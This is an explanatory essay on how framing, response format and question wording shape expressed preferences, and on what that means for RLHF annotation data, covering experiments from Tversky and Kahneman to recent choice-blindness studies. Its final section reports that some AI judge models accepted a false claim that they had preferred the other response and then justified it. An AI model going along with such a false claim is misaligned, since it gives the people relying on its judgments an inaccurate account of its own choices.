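# How AI presentation, framing and elicitation of input shape what humans come to prefer

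## Framing effects and constructed preferences in psychology

People often report different preferences when they are asked the same question in a different form. Psychologists have studied this since the 1960s, mostly with gambles, surveys and imaginary decisions. A *framing effect* is a change in choice or judgment caused by describing the same facts or outcomes differently. *Elicitation* is any procedure for getting people to say or show what they want, such as a rating, a comparison, a question or a written instruction. The findings matter for AI because AI systems now write many of the questions, summaries and lists of options that people respond to, and developers train those systems on the responses.

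The standard example is an epidemic problem from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Students were asked to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs to fight it. One group of 152 read the programs' outcomes described as lives saved, while another group of 155 read them described as deaths.

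| Wording | Sure program | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved (72% chose it) | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is (28%) |
| Deaths | 400 people will die (22% chose it) | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do (78%) |

Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between a sure program and a gamble, with 600 lives at risk. One version described the outcomes as lives saved and the other as deaths. The sure program had the same outcome in both versions, since saving 200 people means that 400 die. The gamble was also the same in both, and every option left 200 survivors on average. Yet the share choosing the sure program was 50 percentage points lower when the outcomes were described as deaths. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

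Some researchers dispute that the two wordings are equivalent. "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, so a reader may take it to mean *at least* 200. The psychologist David Mandel reported in 2014 that most people do read it that way, and that the effect disappeared when the text made clear that the numbers were exact. If so, the two groups were answering somewhat different questions, and the disease problem is weaker evidence of irrationality than textbooks suggest, though it is still good evidence that a few words can change the choices of about half the people in a group.

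### The same bets, chosen and priced

The form in which people give an answer can matter as much as how the options are described. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) paired bets with nearly equal expected value (the average payoff over many plays). In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1, while the long shot gave a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2.

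Safe bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95

Long shot: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

In the first experiment, 173 students were shown pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a long shot, and chose which one they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. If both answers came from a single underlying value, students should have put the higher price on the bet they chose. Students chose the safe bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the long shot. 127 students did this every time they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite inconsistency, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, occurred in only 6% of the cases where students chose the long shot.

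The *response mode* is the form an answer must take, such as choosing, rating, pricing or writing. Here, changing the response mode was enough to reverse the apparent ranking of two bets, an effect psychologists call a preference reversal.

Carelessness is a poor explanation for these reversals. In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money and answered every question three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. Six of them always reversed and five sometimes did. Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview with one man who chose the safe bet all three times. He priced it at 400 points each time, but priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. Someone could exploit those answers by selling him the long shot for 550 points, trading it for the safe bet he prefers, and buying that back for 400, making a profit of 150 points before starting again. Of the 11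 participants the experimenters interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing how this "money pump" worked. The other two insisted that their original answers were how they really felt.

### How people put a preference together

A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations are salient, rather than recalling it from memory. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), argued that many preferences are constructed. Classical theories of rational choice require preferences to stay the same when the options are described differently and when the elicitation method changes. People violate the first requirement in the disease problem and the second in the betting experiments. The term *expressed preference* is therefore useful for what a person says or chooses in a given elicitation,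 which may differ from what the same person would want later or under another wording.

Slovic did not claim that people construct all their preferences. His examples are complex and often unfamiliar decisions about jobs, homes, surgical treatments and the environment. Someone who has ordered the same coffee for ten years presumably remembers liking it.

Several mechanisms can do the constructing. Tversky and Kahneman explained the disease problem by *reference points*. In their prospect theory, people value an outcome as a gain or a loss from some neutral point, and each further unit of gain or loss counts for less than the one before. The word "saved" puts the neutral point at 600 dead. Both programs then offer gains, and because the first 200 lives count for more than the last 200, a sure 200 is worth more than a third of the value of 600:

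v(200) > ⅓ × v(600)

When two programs to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people are described by how many people will be saved, the sure program looks better. Describing them by how many will "die" makes zero deaths the neutral point, so both programs look like losses. The first deaths weigh most, so 400 certain deaths feel worse than a two-thirds chance of 600, and the gamble looks better. People also give losses more weight than gains of the same size, so a difference between two options matters more to them when the text presents it as a disadvantage.

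Reference points do less to explain the bets, where the cause seems to be which attribute the response mode emphasizes. Asking for a price emphasizes the prize, since both are in dollars. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people start from the amount they could win and adjust downward for the odds, but not far enough. In their first experiment, students priced the long shots $3.56 above expected value on average, and the safe bets 7 cents below it. Slovic calls the general principle *compatibility*, meaning that an attribute gets more weight when it matches the scale of the answer. One test replaced the money prizes with things like a week's cinema pass or dinner for two, which weren't in dollars. Reversals fell from 41% to 24%, which suggests that compatibility explains much of the effect but not all of it.

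Asking people to choose tends to bias them toward the option that is better on the most important attribute, perhaps because that choice is easy to justify. Slovic describes a problem about two highway safety programs, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% of people picked the program that saved more lives. Other groups saw the problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programs equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the program that saved more lives.

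The betting experiments varied more than the response mode, since students chose between bets in pairs but priced them one at a time. One participant said that his assessment of the long shot changed "because it wasn't being compared with something." Christopher Hsee, a behavioral scientist at the University of Chicago, studied this difference between *joint* and *separate evaluation*. In a 1996 experiment, Hsee asked people what they would pay for two used music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and an intact cover, the other 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered about $24 for the intact one and $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered about $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one. Hsee attributes this reversal to *evaluability*. Anyone can judge a torn cover on its own, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music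 dictionary until they see one with 20,000. In a 2023 replication of three related experiments by Hsee, people who judged options separately again favored the lesser one, but the expected preference for the better option in side-by-side judgments was less consistent.

In 2007, Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed *query theory*, according to which people decide what something is worth by silently asking themselves a series of questions and answering each from memory. The first question gets the richest set of answers, and those answers interfere with the search for later ones. The researchers argued that people ask more for an object they own than they would pay to get it because owners first look for reasons to keep the object, while buyers first look for reasons to keep their money. To test this, they had people list their thoughts and scored each list from −1 (every reason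 against the object came first) to 1 (every reason for it came first). Sellers scored 0.62 and buyers 0.26. When the researchers told people to start with the question they would normally ask second, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank or disappeared, which shows that the order of thoughts helps cause the price.

The way options are presented, known as *choice architecture*, also affects what people choose. It includes the options' order, number, description and default. A *default* is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked Americans to imagine moving to a state with a given rule on organ donation. When the default was not to donate, 42% said they would be donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate and 79% when there was no default. A *decoy* is an option that hardly anyone wants but that makes a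 similar, better option look good. In a 1992 experiment, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky offered people $6 in cash or an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. When they also offered a second, plainly worse pen, 46% took the elegant pen and 2% took the decoy.

### Experience, competing frames and the size of the effects

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit the finding of preference reversals, as they put it, at least as far as economics was concerned. They listed thirteen possible flaws in the earlier experiments, including weak incentives and the fact that psychologists had run them, and designed a study to remove these flaws, but the reversals persisted. Slovic recounts further failed attempts to eliminate them, with larger stakes and with cash laid out on the desk. Two teams succeeded in the 1990s, in market settings where people made the same decision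 repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent.

Plott later used evidence of this kind to develop the *discovered preference hypothesis*, which holds that people have stable preferences but lack immediate access to them. On this view, first answers to an unfamiliar question are impulsive, and practice with real consequences brings behavior into line with what the person wanted all along. The market experiments fit this hypothesis, but they also fit an account in which people who keep losing money learn to be consistent and would have settled on some other ranking had the market started them elsewhere. We therefore cannot tell which account is right from the disappearance of a reversal. On either account, removing a reversal takes repetition, feedback and a penalty, and a person who answers an unfamiliar question once gets none of them.

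Another limit, noted by the political scientist James Druckman, is that most framing experiments show each person one frame and allow no discussion, whereas in politics people usually hear both sides and argue. He added those conditions in experiments published in 2004. Framing effects shrank and often vanished when participants also read the opposite frame, or when they talked in groups whose members had seen different frames. The large effects found in the laboratory are therefore a poor guide to public debate, but a fair guide to settings where a single source supplies the description and nobody disputes it.

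Researchers still dispute how large these effects are on average. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects of choice architecture, or "nudges," from 212 publications and found an average of 0.43 of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call small to medium. But journals publish successes more readily than failures, which inflates such averages. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected the same data for this and got 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.14. The estimate dropped from 0.25 to zero for interventions that change the information people see, and from 0.58 to 0.12 for those that change the structure of the options, such as defaults. The estimate for structural changes remains very uncertain, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.43. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason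 to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, used another correction and also found an average near zero.

By the measure that Maier and colleagues used, the pooled data were about equally likely with an average effect and without one, so "no evidence" here does not mean "no effect." They also found that effects differed between studies in nearly every category, so some nudges may work well even where the mean is zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) criticizes their correction for publication bias. The correction assumes that true effects are spread symmetrically around their mean. Because 91% of the published estimates are positive, that assumption implies that many studies in which nudges backfired were never published. If most nudges do little and a few do a lot, the same data could arise with hardly any suppression. A method that drops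 the symmetry assumption and uses only positive results gives an average of 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60. That average is narrower in scope, since it leaves out the nudges that failed or backfired.

Trials with complete records avoid the problem. According to *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos obtained every trial from two "nudge units," teams that test such interventions for public agencies. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, take-up of whatever the agency was promoting rose by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in journal articles. The 1.4-point figure is probably the best available estimate of a typical nudge's effect at scale, which is small but reliable.

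It is less clear that "typical" means much here. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objects to averaging such different interventions at all. Replication Index notes, for example, that the largest effect in the collection, over three standard deviations, comes from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Averaging this with, say, the effect of a reminder letter can't predict how a chatbot's list of options will affect the person reading it, which would take an experiment on the list itself.

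### How AI training uses people's choices

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is a method that trains an AI to produce outputs that people will probably prefer. A language model first writes two responses to the same prompt, and an *annotator*, whom the developer pays to judge outputs, picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives any output a score. The developer then adjusts the first model so that its outputs score higher. The method suits tasks with no correct answer, such as writing a poem, and relies on judging being easier than writing. Lambert points out in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that people can say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one.

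To turn choices into scores, developers generally use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(score A − score B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

Equal scores give a 50% chance of choosing A. A one-point lead for A raises it to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

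The formula assumes that each output has one value for the person judging it, and that only the difference between two values affects the choice. It allows people to be inconsistent, but treats the inconsistency as random. It has no term for the wording of the question or the response mode.

The disease problem shows what goes wrong when that assumption fails. Under the "saved" wording, 72% chose the sure program, which implies that it scores 0.94 points above the gamble. Under the "die" wording, only 22% chose it, which implies that it scores 1.27 points below. If a developer had not recorded which wording each person saw and pooled the two groups, the scores would come out nearly equal, and the model would represent people as close to indifferent, although neither group was.

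The formula also implies that adding a third option does not change the odds between the first two. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course materials, calls this the independence of irrelevant alternatives and notes that it makes learning tractable because each item then needs only one score. People's choices in Simonson and Tversky's pen experiment violated it. Adding the decoy changed the odds of choosing the elegant pen over the cash from 36 to 64 to 46 to 52. Lambert counts sensitivity to framing among several reasons to doubt that a single score can represent what annotators want.

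### Telling a changed answer from a changed preference

A new wording can produce a new answer in at least three ways. It may change only the answer, because the person misread the question or the response scale steered them toward a certain number, while what they want stays the same. It may change what the person wants at that moment, so that they would have acted on the new preference if given the chance. Or it may change their preference lastingly, so that the change is still there days or weeks later, when they meet the same issue in other words.

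Researchers need different measurements to distinguish a changed answer, a changed momentary preference and a lasting change in preference. To separate the first two, a researcher can test the same person again in the same session with reversed wording, a different response mode, or a choice with real consequences. If the shift appears only in the original format, probably only the answer changed. To find a lasting change, the researcher has to measure the preference before the exposure and again after a delay, using neutral wording, and compare the result with people who were never exposed, because ratings drift anyway.

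By this standard, the disease problem shows only that answers changed, because each person answered one imaginary question once. The third betting experiment shows more, because students staked real money on both their choices and their prices. They seem to have wanted the safe bet when choosing and valued the long shot more when pricing. But the experiment had no follow-up, so it cannot show whether either preference lasted.

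Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, had 28 students rate features of a job, such as a short commute or a private office, before the students knew of any offer. The students then chose between two invented offers that were about equally attractive, rated the features again, and rated them a third time a week later. At the moment of choice, they rated the good features of the job they were choosing as better, and its drawbacks as milder, than they had at first. A week later the ratings had returned to their original levels. In a second experiment, with 82 students, the shift disappeared within 15 minutes.

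This is the most direct evidence that constructed preferences fade, but it is limited. The samples were small, the jobs were imaginary, and before the third rating the students learned that both companies had moved out of state, so they had no reason to hold on to their choice. The importance ratings also fit this pattern less well than the desirability ratings. On a scale from 0 to 8, the importance of features that counted against the chosen job fell from 5.7 before the decision to 4.57 at the decision, and recovered only to 4.75 a week later. Each student in the first experiment also made only one choice, which is different from meeting the same framing every day for months. Testing that situation would require repeated exposure, a comparison group and a much longer delay.

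## How question wording and displays change the feedback used to train AI

When annotators compare two AI outputs, the developer chooses the wording of the question and the display. The usual RLHF formula includes neither, as if they had no effect on the answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) designed questions, displays and annotator training to push people's answers toward the formula that the algorithm would later apply to those answers.

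Their participants compared short drives by a vehicle in a simple grid game. The vehicle loses a point for each move (two on brick roads), gains one for a coin, gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. A rule like this, which assigns points to events, is called a *reward function*. In ordinary RLHF, nobody knows the annotators' reward function. Here the researchers taught every participant the points but hid them from the algorithm, so they could check how much of the reward function it recovered.

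### Two ways to judge a drive

People who agree on the points can still disagree about which of two unfinished drives is better. They may go by *partial return*, the sum of the rewards collected during the drive. Most RLHF algorithms assume that they do:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(return of A − return of B)

Or they may go by *regret*, which is what the drive lost relative to the best possible play. Write V* for the highest total the vehicle can still get from a given position. In a game without chance,

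regret = V*(start) − [return + V*(end)]

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(regret of B − regret of A)

Suppose that each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 point and can be collected once, and the goal adds 50 points and is 6 moves away. The best total from the start is then 50 − 6 = 44 points.

| | Drive A | Drive B |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | 3 moves away from the goal, 2 coins | 3 moves toward the goal, no coins |
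| Return | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Best total still available afterwards | 50 − 9 = 41 | 50 − 3 = 47 |
| Regret | 44 − (−1 + 41) = 4 | 44 − (−3 + 47) = 0 |

Someone who judges by partial return chooses A with probability logistic(2), or 0.88, while someone who judges by regret does so with probability logistic(−4), or 0.02.

The difference matters when the algorithm assumes the wrong rule. Suppose a person picks B because it heads for the goal, but the algorithm assumes they judged by partial return. Both drives took three moves, so their returns differ only by the two coins, and the algorithm treats the choice as evidence that coins are bad. Hiring more annotators wouldn't help if they all judged by regret, because their choices would all support the same wrong conclusion.

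A third rule, the *change in expected return*, differs from regret when outcomes are partly random. It is the return plus V*(end), minus V*(start), so it depends on where the vehicle actually ended up. One version of the game has tunnels that send the vehicle to a random exit. Far from the goal, entering a tunnel is a good decision and carries no regret, even if the vehicle comes out farther away, but that bad luck lowers the change in expected return. Without chance, the change in expected return is regret with the sign reversed, and the two rules produce the same choices.

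### Changing the display, the training or the question

In the first experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed one group each drive's partial return, labeled "score," and another group its regret, labeled "opportunity cost." A third group saw only the drives. Everyone answered "Which shows better behavior?" for 35 to 50 pairs of drives, without being told to use the numbers. In the groups that saw numbers, about three quarters of choices fit the measure displayed. This was a proof of concept, since designers can compute these numbers only if they already know the reward function.

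The second experiment instead trained participants to calculate one of the two quantities. They practiced on pairs of drives with feedback, then judged 50 pairs on a new map without feedback. The question also differed between groups. One group answered "which path has the highest score so far?" and the other "which path has the highest biggest possible final score," while the comparison group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The results therefore combine the effects of the training and the question.

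A third experiment changed only the question. The comparison group again saw "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage judgments by partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage judgments by regret. They chose these wordings by a ranked vote among themselves. In a follow-up with the random tunnels, they tried "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage judgments by change in expected return.

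| Intervention | Target rule | People (target group / comparison group) | Choices that fit the rule (comparison → target group) | Learned reward function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% → 75.3% | Better |
| Showing the quantity | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% → 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | Better |
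| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | Better |
| Question only | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | Better |
| Question only | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | Better |
| Question only, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% → 69.4% | Better |
| Question only, with tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% → 61.2% | Mixed |

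To fill the last column, the researchers used the target rule to fit a reward function to the choices, then computed the best way to drive under that function. They counted the result as near-optimal if it scored more than 90% of the way from random driving to perfect driving. They then compared how often each group's choices led to a near-optimal result.

Question wording had the weakest effect. Asking about immediate outcomes raised the share of choices that fit partial return by about 10 points, a statistically significant increase. Asking about decision-making had no detectable effect on the share that fit regret. In the tunnel game, neither wording moved people significantly toward its target, but asking which path people would "prefer to start with" had the unintended effect of moving them significantly toward regret.

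Only people who had learned partial return carried their training over to a new game, in which a spaceship heads for Earth. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to compute regret and then learning a second game tired people out. Participants in the regret group did report more trouble focusing, but their average was 2.4 on a scale from 1 ("very easy") to 7 ("very difficult"), which isn't much fatigue. The researchers' other explanation seems stronger to me than it did to them, but only because 73% of choices in the comparison group already fit regret and no intervention in any of the experiments raised that figure above 76%.

 

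The learned reward function improved in that case even though the choices fit regret no better than before, which is odd. The researchers judged these improvements by eye from the plotted curves, without a statistical test, so the last column is weaker evidence than the one before it.

In the one clear failure in that column, people trained on partial return followed the rule closely, yet the algorithm learned a worse reward function from their choices. Adding the same amount to the reward for every move doesn't change the difference in partial return between two drives of equal length, so choices between such drives can't show whether moving gains or loses points. If the learned reward function gives points for moving, the vehicle may keep driving and never go to the goal. Pairs in which one drive ends early can fix this, but the random sample lacked some of the pairs it needed. Results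 improved when the researchers added 50 computer-labeled pairs in which one drive reached the goal early. Getting people to follow the assumed rule is therefore not enough if the pairs they compare leave out necessary information.

All the groups after the first experiment were tiny, and the significance tests counted individual choices rather than participants. Each participant made about 50 choices, so one or two unusual people could have shifted a result. The researchers removed 19 of 49 participants from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. The large effects of displays and training are probably real despite these problems, but the 10-point effect of wording came from only nine people per group and should be replicated.

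A developer could also change the formula instead of trying to change how people choose. Under the neutral question, 69.9% of choices fit regret and only 54.8% fit partial return, so regret better describes what people do unprompted. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that partial return is simpler to learn with, and that even a perfect description of human judgment might be too hard to compute with. That is a reasonable engineering argument, but it means changing people's answers for technical convenience.

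### Did the preference change, or only the answer?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their method doesn't change a person's reward function, only how the person uses it to express a preference. They are probably right for this game, largely because everyone learned the same point values and the researchers dropped participants who failed a test on the rules.

The best evidence comes from a survey after the training. The researchers asked people how often they had agreed that the better path was always the one the rule favored, on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). People trained on regret averaged 6.3. People trained on partial return averaged 4.2, close to the midpoint, although 75.5% of their choices fit the rule. In the partial return group, at least, the training seems to have changed people's answers but not their views of good driving. This is unsurprising,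 because applying the partial return rule means working out which path has the highest score so far, which is arithmetic.

One possible objection is that the interventions just taught people the points more thoroughly. The researchers answer that choices would then have fit both rules better, whereas in the three main experiments each group's choices fit its own target best. The tunnel game supports this answer less well, because the people who were asked which path they would "prefer to start with" gave the answers that fit both rules best, though the differences were small and the two rules often agree. The researchers also had to remove only 1 of 11 people from the group trained on regret, compared with 9 of 19 in each of the other two groups, so learning to compute regret may have taught people something about the game itself.

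The display experiment is harder to interpret. Seeing an "opportunity cost" next to every drive may change a person's preference, at least for that session, by leading them to think that lost opportunities are what matters. Nobody asked the participants the neutral question again a week later, so the experiments can't show whether any change lasted.

Real annotators aren't given a list of points. Someone comparing two replies to a grieving person may have no settled view on how to weigh comfort against practical advice, and may form one while reading the question. If Slovic is right about constructed preferences, that person has no finished reward function that the wording could leave unchanged. The claim that wording changes only how people express their preferences would need a separate test with annotators who judge text by their own standards.

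The rules also apply only partly to language models, because most RLHF for these models compares single replies, where partial return and regret are equivalent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to matter more for long conversations and multi-step tasks, where an annotator might judge either what an AI has achieved so far or how well it is positioned to finish.

### Ratings and rankings

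For language models, the older question is whether annotators should score each response separately or choose between two. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rate 1,000 responses from 1 to 7 and had others compare the same responses in 500 pairs, with "equal" as a third option. The researchers then checked whether people chose the response with the higher rating.

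Ratings and comparisons gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs. Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one format and a winner in the other. The two formats favored the same response in 27.3% of pairs and opposite responses in 14.2%, which resemble the preference reversals in the betting experiments. Thirteen people did the ratings and thirteen others the comparisons, so some of the disagreement is between people rather than formats. Even within the comparison format, one worker's choice agreed with the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting half a point when just one side called it a tie. The study therefore shows that the formats produce different data, but not that any individual's preference changed.

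When one AI model gives both ratings and choices, differences between annotators can't explain a mismatch. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo gave both kinds of feedback, and its ratings and choices matched for 42% of pairs and picked opposite winners in about 9%. Bansal and colleagues also showed two responses together and asked for a score for each. The order of these scores disagreed with the separately collected ratings in 58% of 500 comparisons. Seeing the responses side by side may therefore matter as much as whether the answer is a number, which recalls Hsee's study of music dictionaries.

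The format also affected which AI looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices. They had a small language model write 64 answers to each of 553 instructions, and used each reward model to pick the best. Human judges then compared the picks with answers from an older OpenAI model. When the judges chose between answers, using the choice-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points over an unselected answer, compared with 5.3 points for the rating-trained one. When the judges rated answers separately, the gains were 4.3 points for the choice-trained model and 5 for the rating-trained one. The rating-trained model's small lead in the second test may be chance, but the choice-trained model no longer had a clear advantage. A developer who trains and tests with the same format could therefore think an AI is better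 when its advantage comes from the matching formats.

Later studies disagree about which format to use, partly because they measure different things. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that appealing but irrelevant features swayed AI judges more when they compared two responses than when they scored one at a time. *AIR* (2025), which studied how to build preference data with AI annotators, also recommends scoring single responses because this led to better-performing models. We can't infer from either result how human annotators would behave.

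*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proposes asking people how much they would pay to get the better response, because a plain choice records trivial and huge differences in the same way. Five people priced over 25,000 pairs. They priced the difference at 6.34 in a pair where the worse response didn't answer the question, and at 0.13 in a pair where both responses were accurate and one was just more formal and informative. Training on the prices gave a mean squared error 56% lower than training on choices alone, so the prices did contain information about the strength of a preference. But pricing is also a response mode with its own biases, as the bets showed. A simpler compromise is a scale from "much better" to "about the same." *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used one and kept only the "much better" ratings for its tests, since the "slightly better" ones often changed when people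 repeated the task.

### Preference collection as survey design

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* that AI developers should learn from survey research, and point out that few AI researchers have any training in data collection. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) reports an earlier experiment in which changing the layout of an annotation task changed the share of tweets that people labeled as hate speech or offensive language, as well as the predictions of models trained on those labels. One version produced the worst models for offensive language and the best for hate speech, so no version was obviously the right one to use.

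Replacing people with AI annotators does not solve this. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) had seven language models label 3,000 tweets under twelve task designs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the median agreement was 0.91 when a model repeated the same design and 0.76 across designs. Changing the design affected the models' labels more than five versions of the form had affected people's. Repeating a question in the same form or keeping only the models' high-confidence labels would have hidden the problem.

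D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is part survey and part content moderation. Annotators report what they think, as survey respondents do, but they also apply someone else's rules, as moderators do, because developers tell them in advance what counts as good behavior. D'Alonzo and colleagues reviewed OpenAI's public documents since 2017 and concluded that outsiders cannot judge whose values the data contain, because developers disclose too little about how they select and instruct annotators. The driving game is an extreme case of this mixture, because when people have learned a rule and a question tells them to apply it, their answers are mainly evidence about the instructions.

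Vague instructions cause a different problem, because annotators may interpret the same word differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each could answer consistently, so repeating the question would not reveal the problem. The developer should rewrite the question if annotators disagree because they read the word differently, whereas a difference in values might justify building an AI that adapts to each user.

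Even a perfectly worded question can only measure preferences between the responses people are shown. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) used a method that automatically finds the features on which paired responses tend to differ. It compared two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, in which participants received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differed mostly in style, tone and whether the AI engaged with the topic. Community Alignment's came from one model, which wrote four responses with deliberately diverse values, and these differed in content, such as whether they brought up environmental issues. If a developer chooses only responses that reflect secular values, the feedback can't show whether people would have preferred a religious answer, no matter how many annotators take part.

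## Unstable judgments in AI training data

Even when a question is well worded, annotators may give answers they would not repeat, because some have no settled view of what they are judging. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped annotators' choices to see whether they would notice. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for people who had given very different scores to nearly identical items.

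### Choice blindness

Wu adapted a psychology experiment that used a card trick. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After six of the choices, the experimenter handed over a photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. Three of those times, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead. People noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened, and some praised features that only the swapped face had. *Choice blindness* means failing to notice that someone has replaced one's choice with another, often while giving reasons for the replacement.

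Participants may have noticed the swaps and been too polite to object. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews afterwards ruled this out. But a later study, *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, reports that the share of undetected swaps had fallen from 87% to 70% by the end of the experiment, so some people either kept quiet or realised later.

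Wu recruited 50 people through the paid-study website Prolific and had each compare 20 pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. After half of the choices, Wu showed participants one response on a new page, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice. In four of these ten cases, the page showed the response they had rejected. The page left out the other response and had no A or B label.

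People objected in 18 of the 200 swap trials (9%), and 39 of the 50 people never objected. One annotator had compared two answers about why people call Lucifer the "morning star" and chosen the one that traced the name to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer instead, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The annotator praised its "specific and accurate information" and repeated its line about being the brightest object after the moon and the sun.

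AI models then sorted the justifications by which response they described, and Wu reports a manual check of the results. More justifications fit the response the person had originally chosen, which was no longer on the screen (69 cases, or 34.5%), than fit the swapped response, as in the Lucifer example (42 cases, or 21%). Another 71 (35.5%) were too vague to place, such as "Good response. I like it." Nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports evidence from pupil measurements that people can register a swap without saying so.

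Wu replies that privately noticing a swap makes no difference to training, because annotation platforms record only the choice. But this also limits what the experiment can show about training data, because each person chose before the swap and the original label was still correct. Normal annotation does not swap answers, and Wu acknowledges that professional platforms often keep both responses on screen, so the 91% of swaps that passed without objection is not an error rate for RLHF labels. The result matters more to developers who ask for written reasons as proof of care, because people's justifications for swapped responses were as long as their genuine ones and took as much time. Software can also reverse labels. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, where correcting the scores changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. Someone found the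 bug months after release by inspecting the data manually.

The experiment suggests that many annotators had weak preferences. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, where chance would give 50%, so many pairs were probably close calls. The sample is large enough to show that annotators don't object to most swaps in this setup, but Wu's 95% interval of 86.2% to 94.2% is probably too narrow because it treats four trials from one person as independent.

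Some people's stated reasons changed, but Wu didn't ask anyone to choose again, so we don't know whether their preferences changed too. In earlier studies that Wu cites, swapping people's choices between faces carried over into their later choices, and swapping their answers on a political survey shifted their voting intentions.

### AI judges instead of people

Many developers use AI models instead of human annotators to compare responses. Wu tested 15 models from 2024 and 2025 on 200 pairs of responses. After each model picked a response and gave reasons, Wu calmly thanked it for preferring the other one and asked it to elaborate. Nine models corrected this mistake about their choice almost every time, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33% of trials. Unlike the human annotators, the models could reread their first answer, which stayed in the conversation.

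In another version, the models first gave only a letter, without reasons. Four of the 15 then accepted the false claim significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu concludes that detection relies on shallow text matching. That may be true of those four, but six models caught nearly every mistake with or without written reasons.

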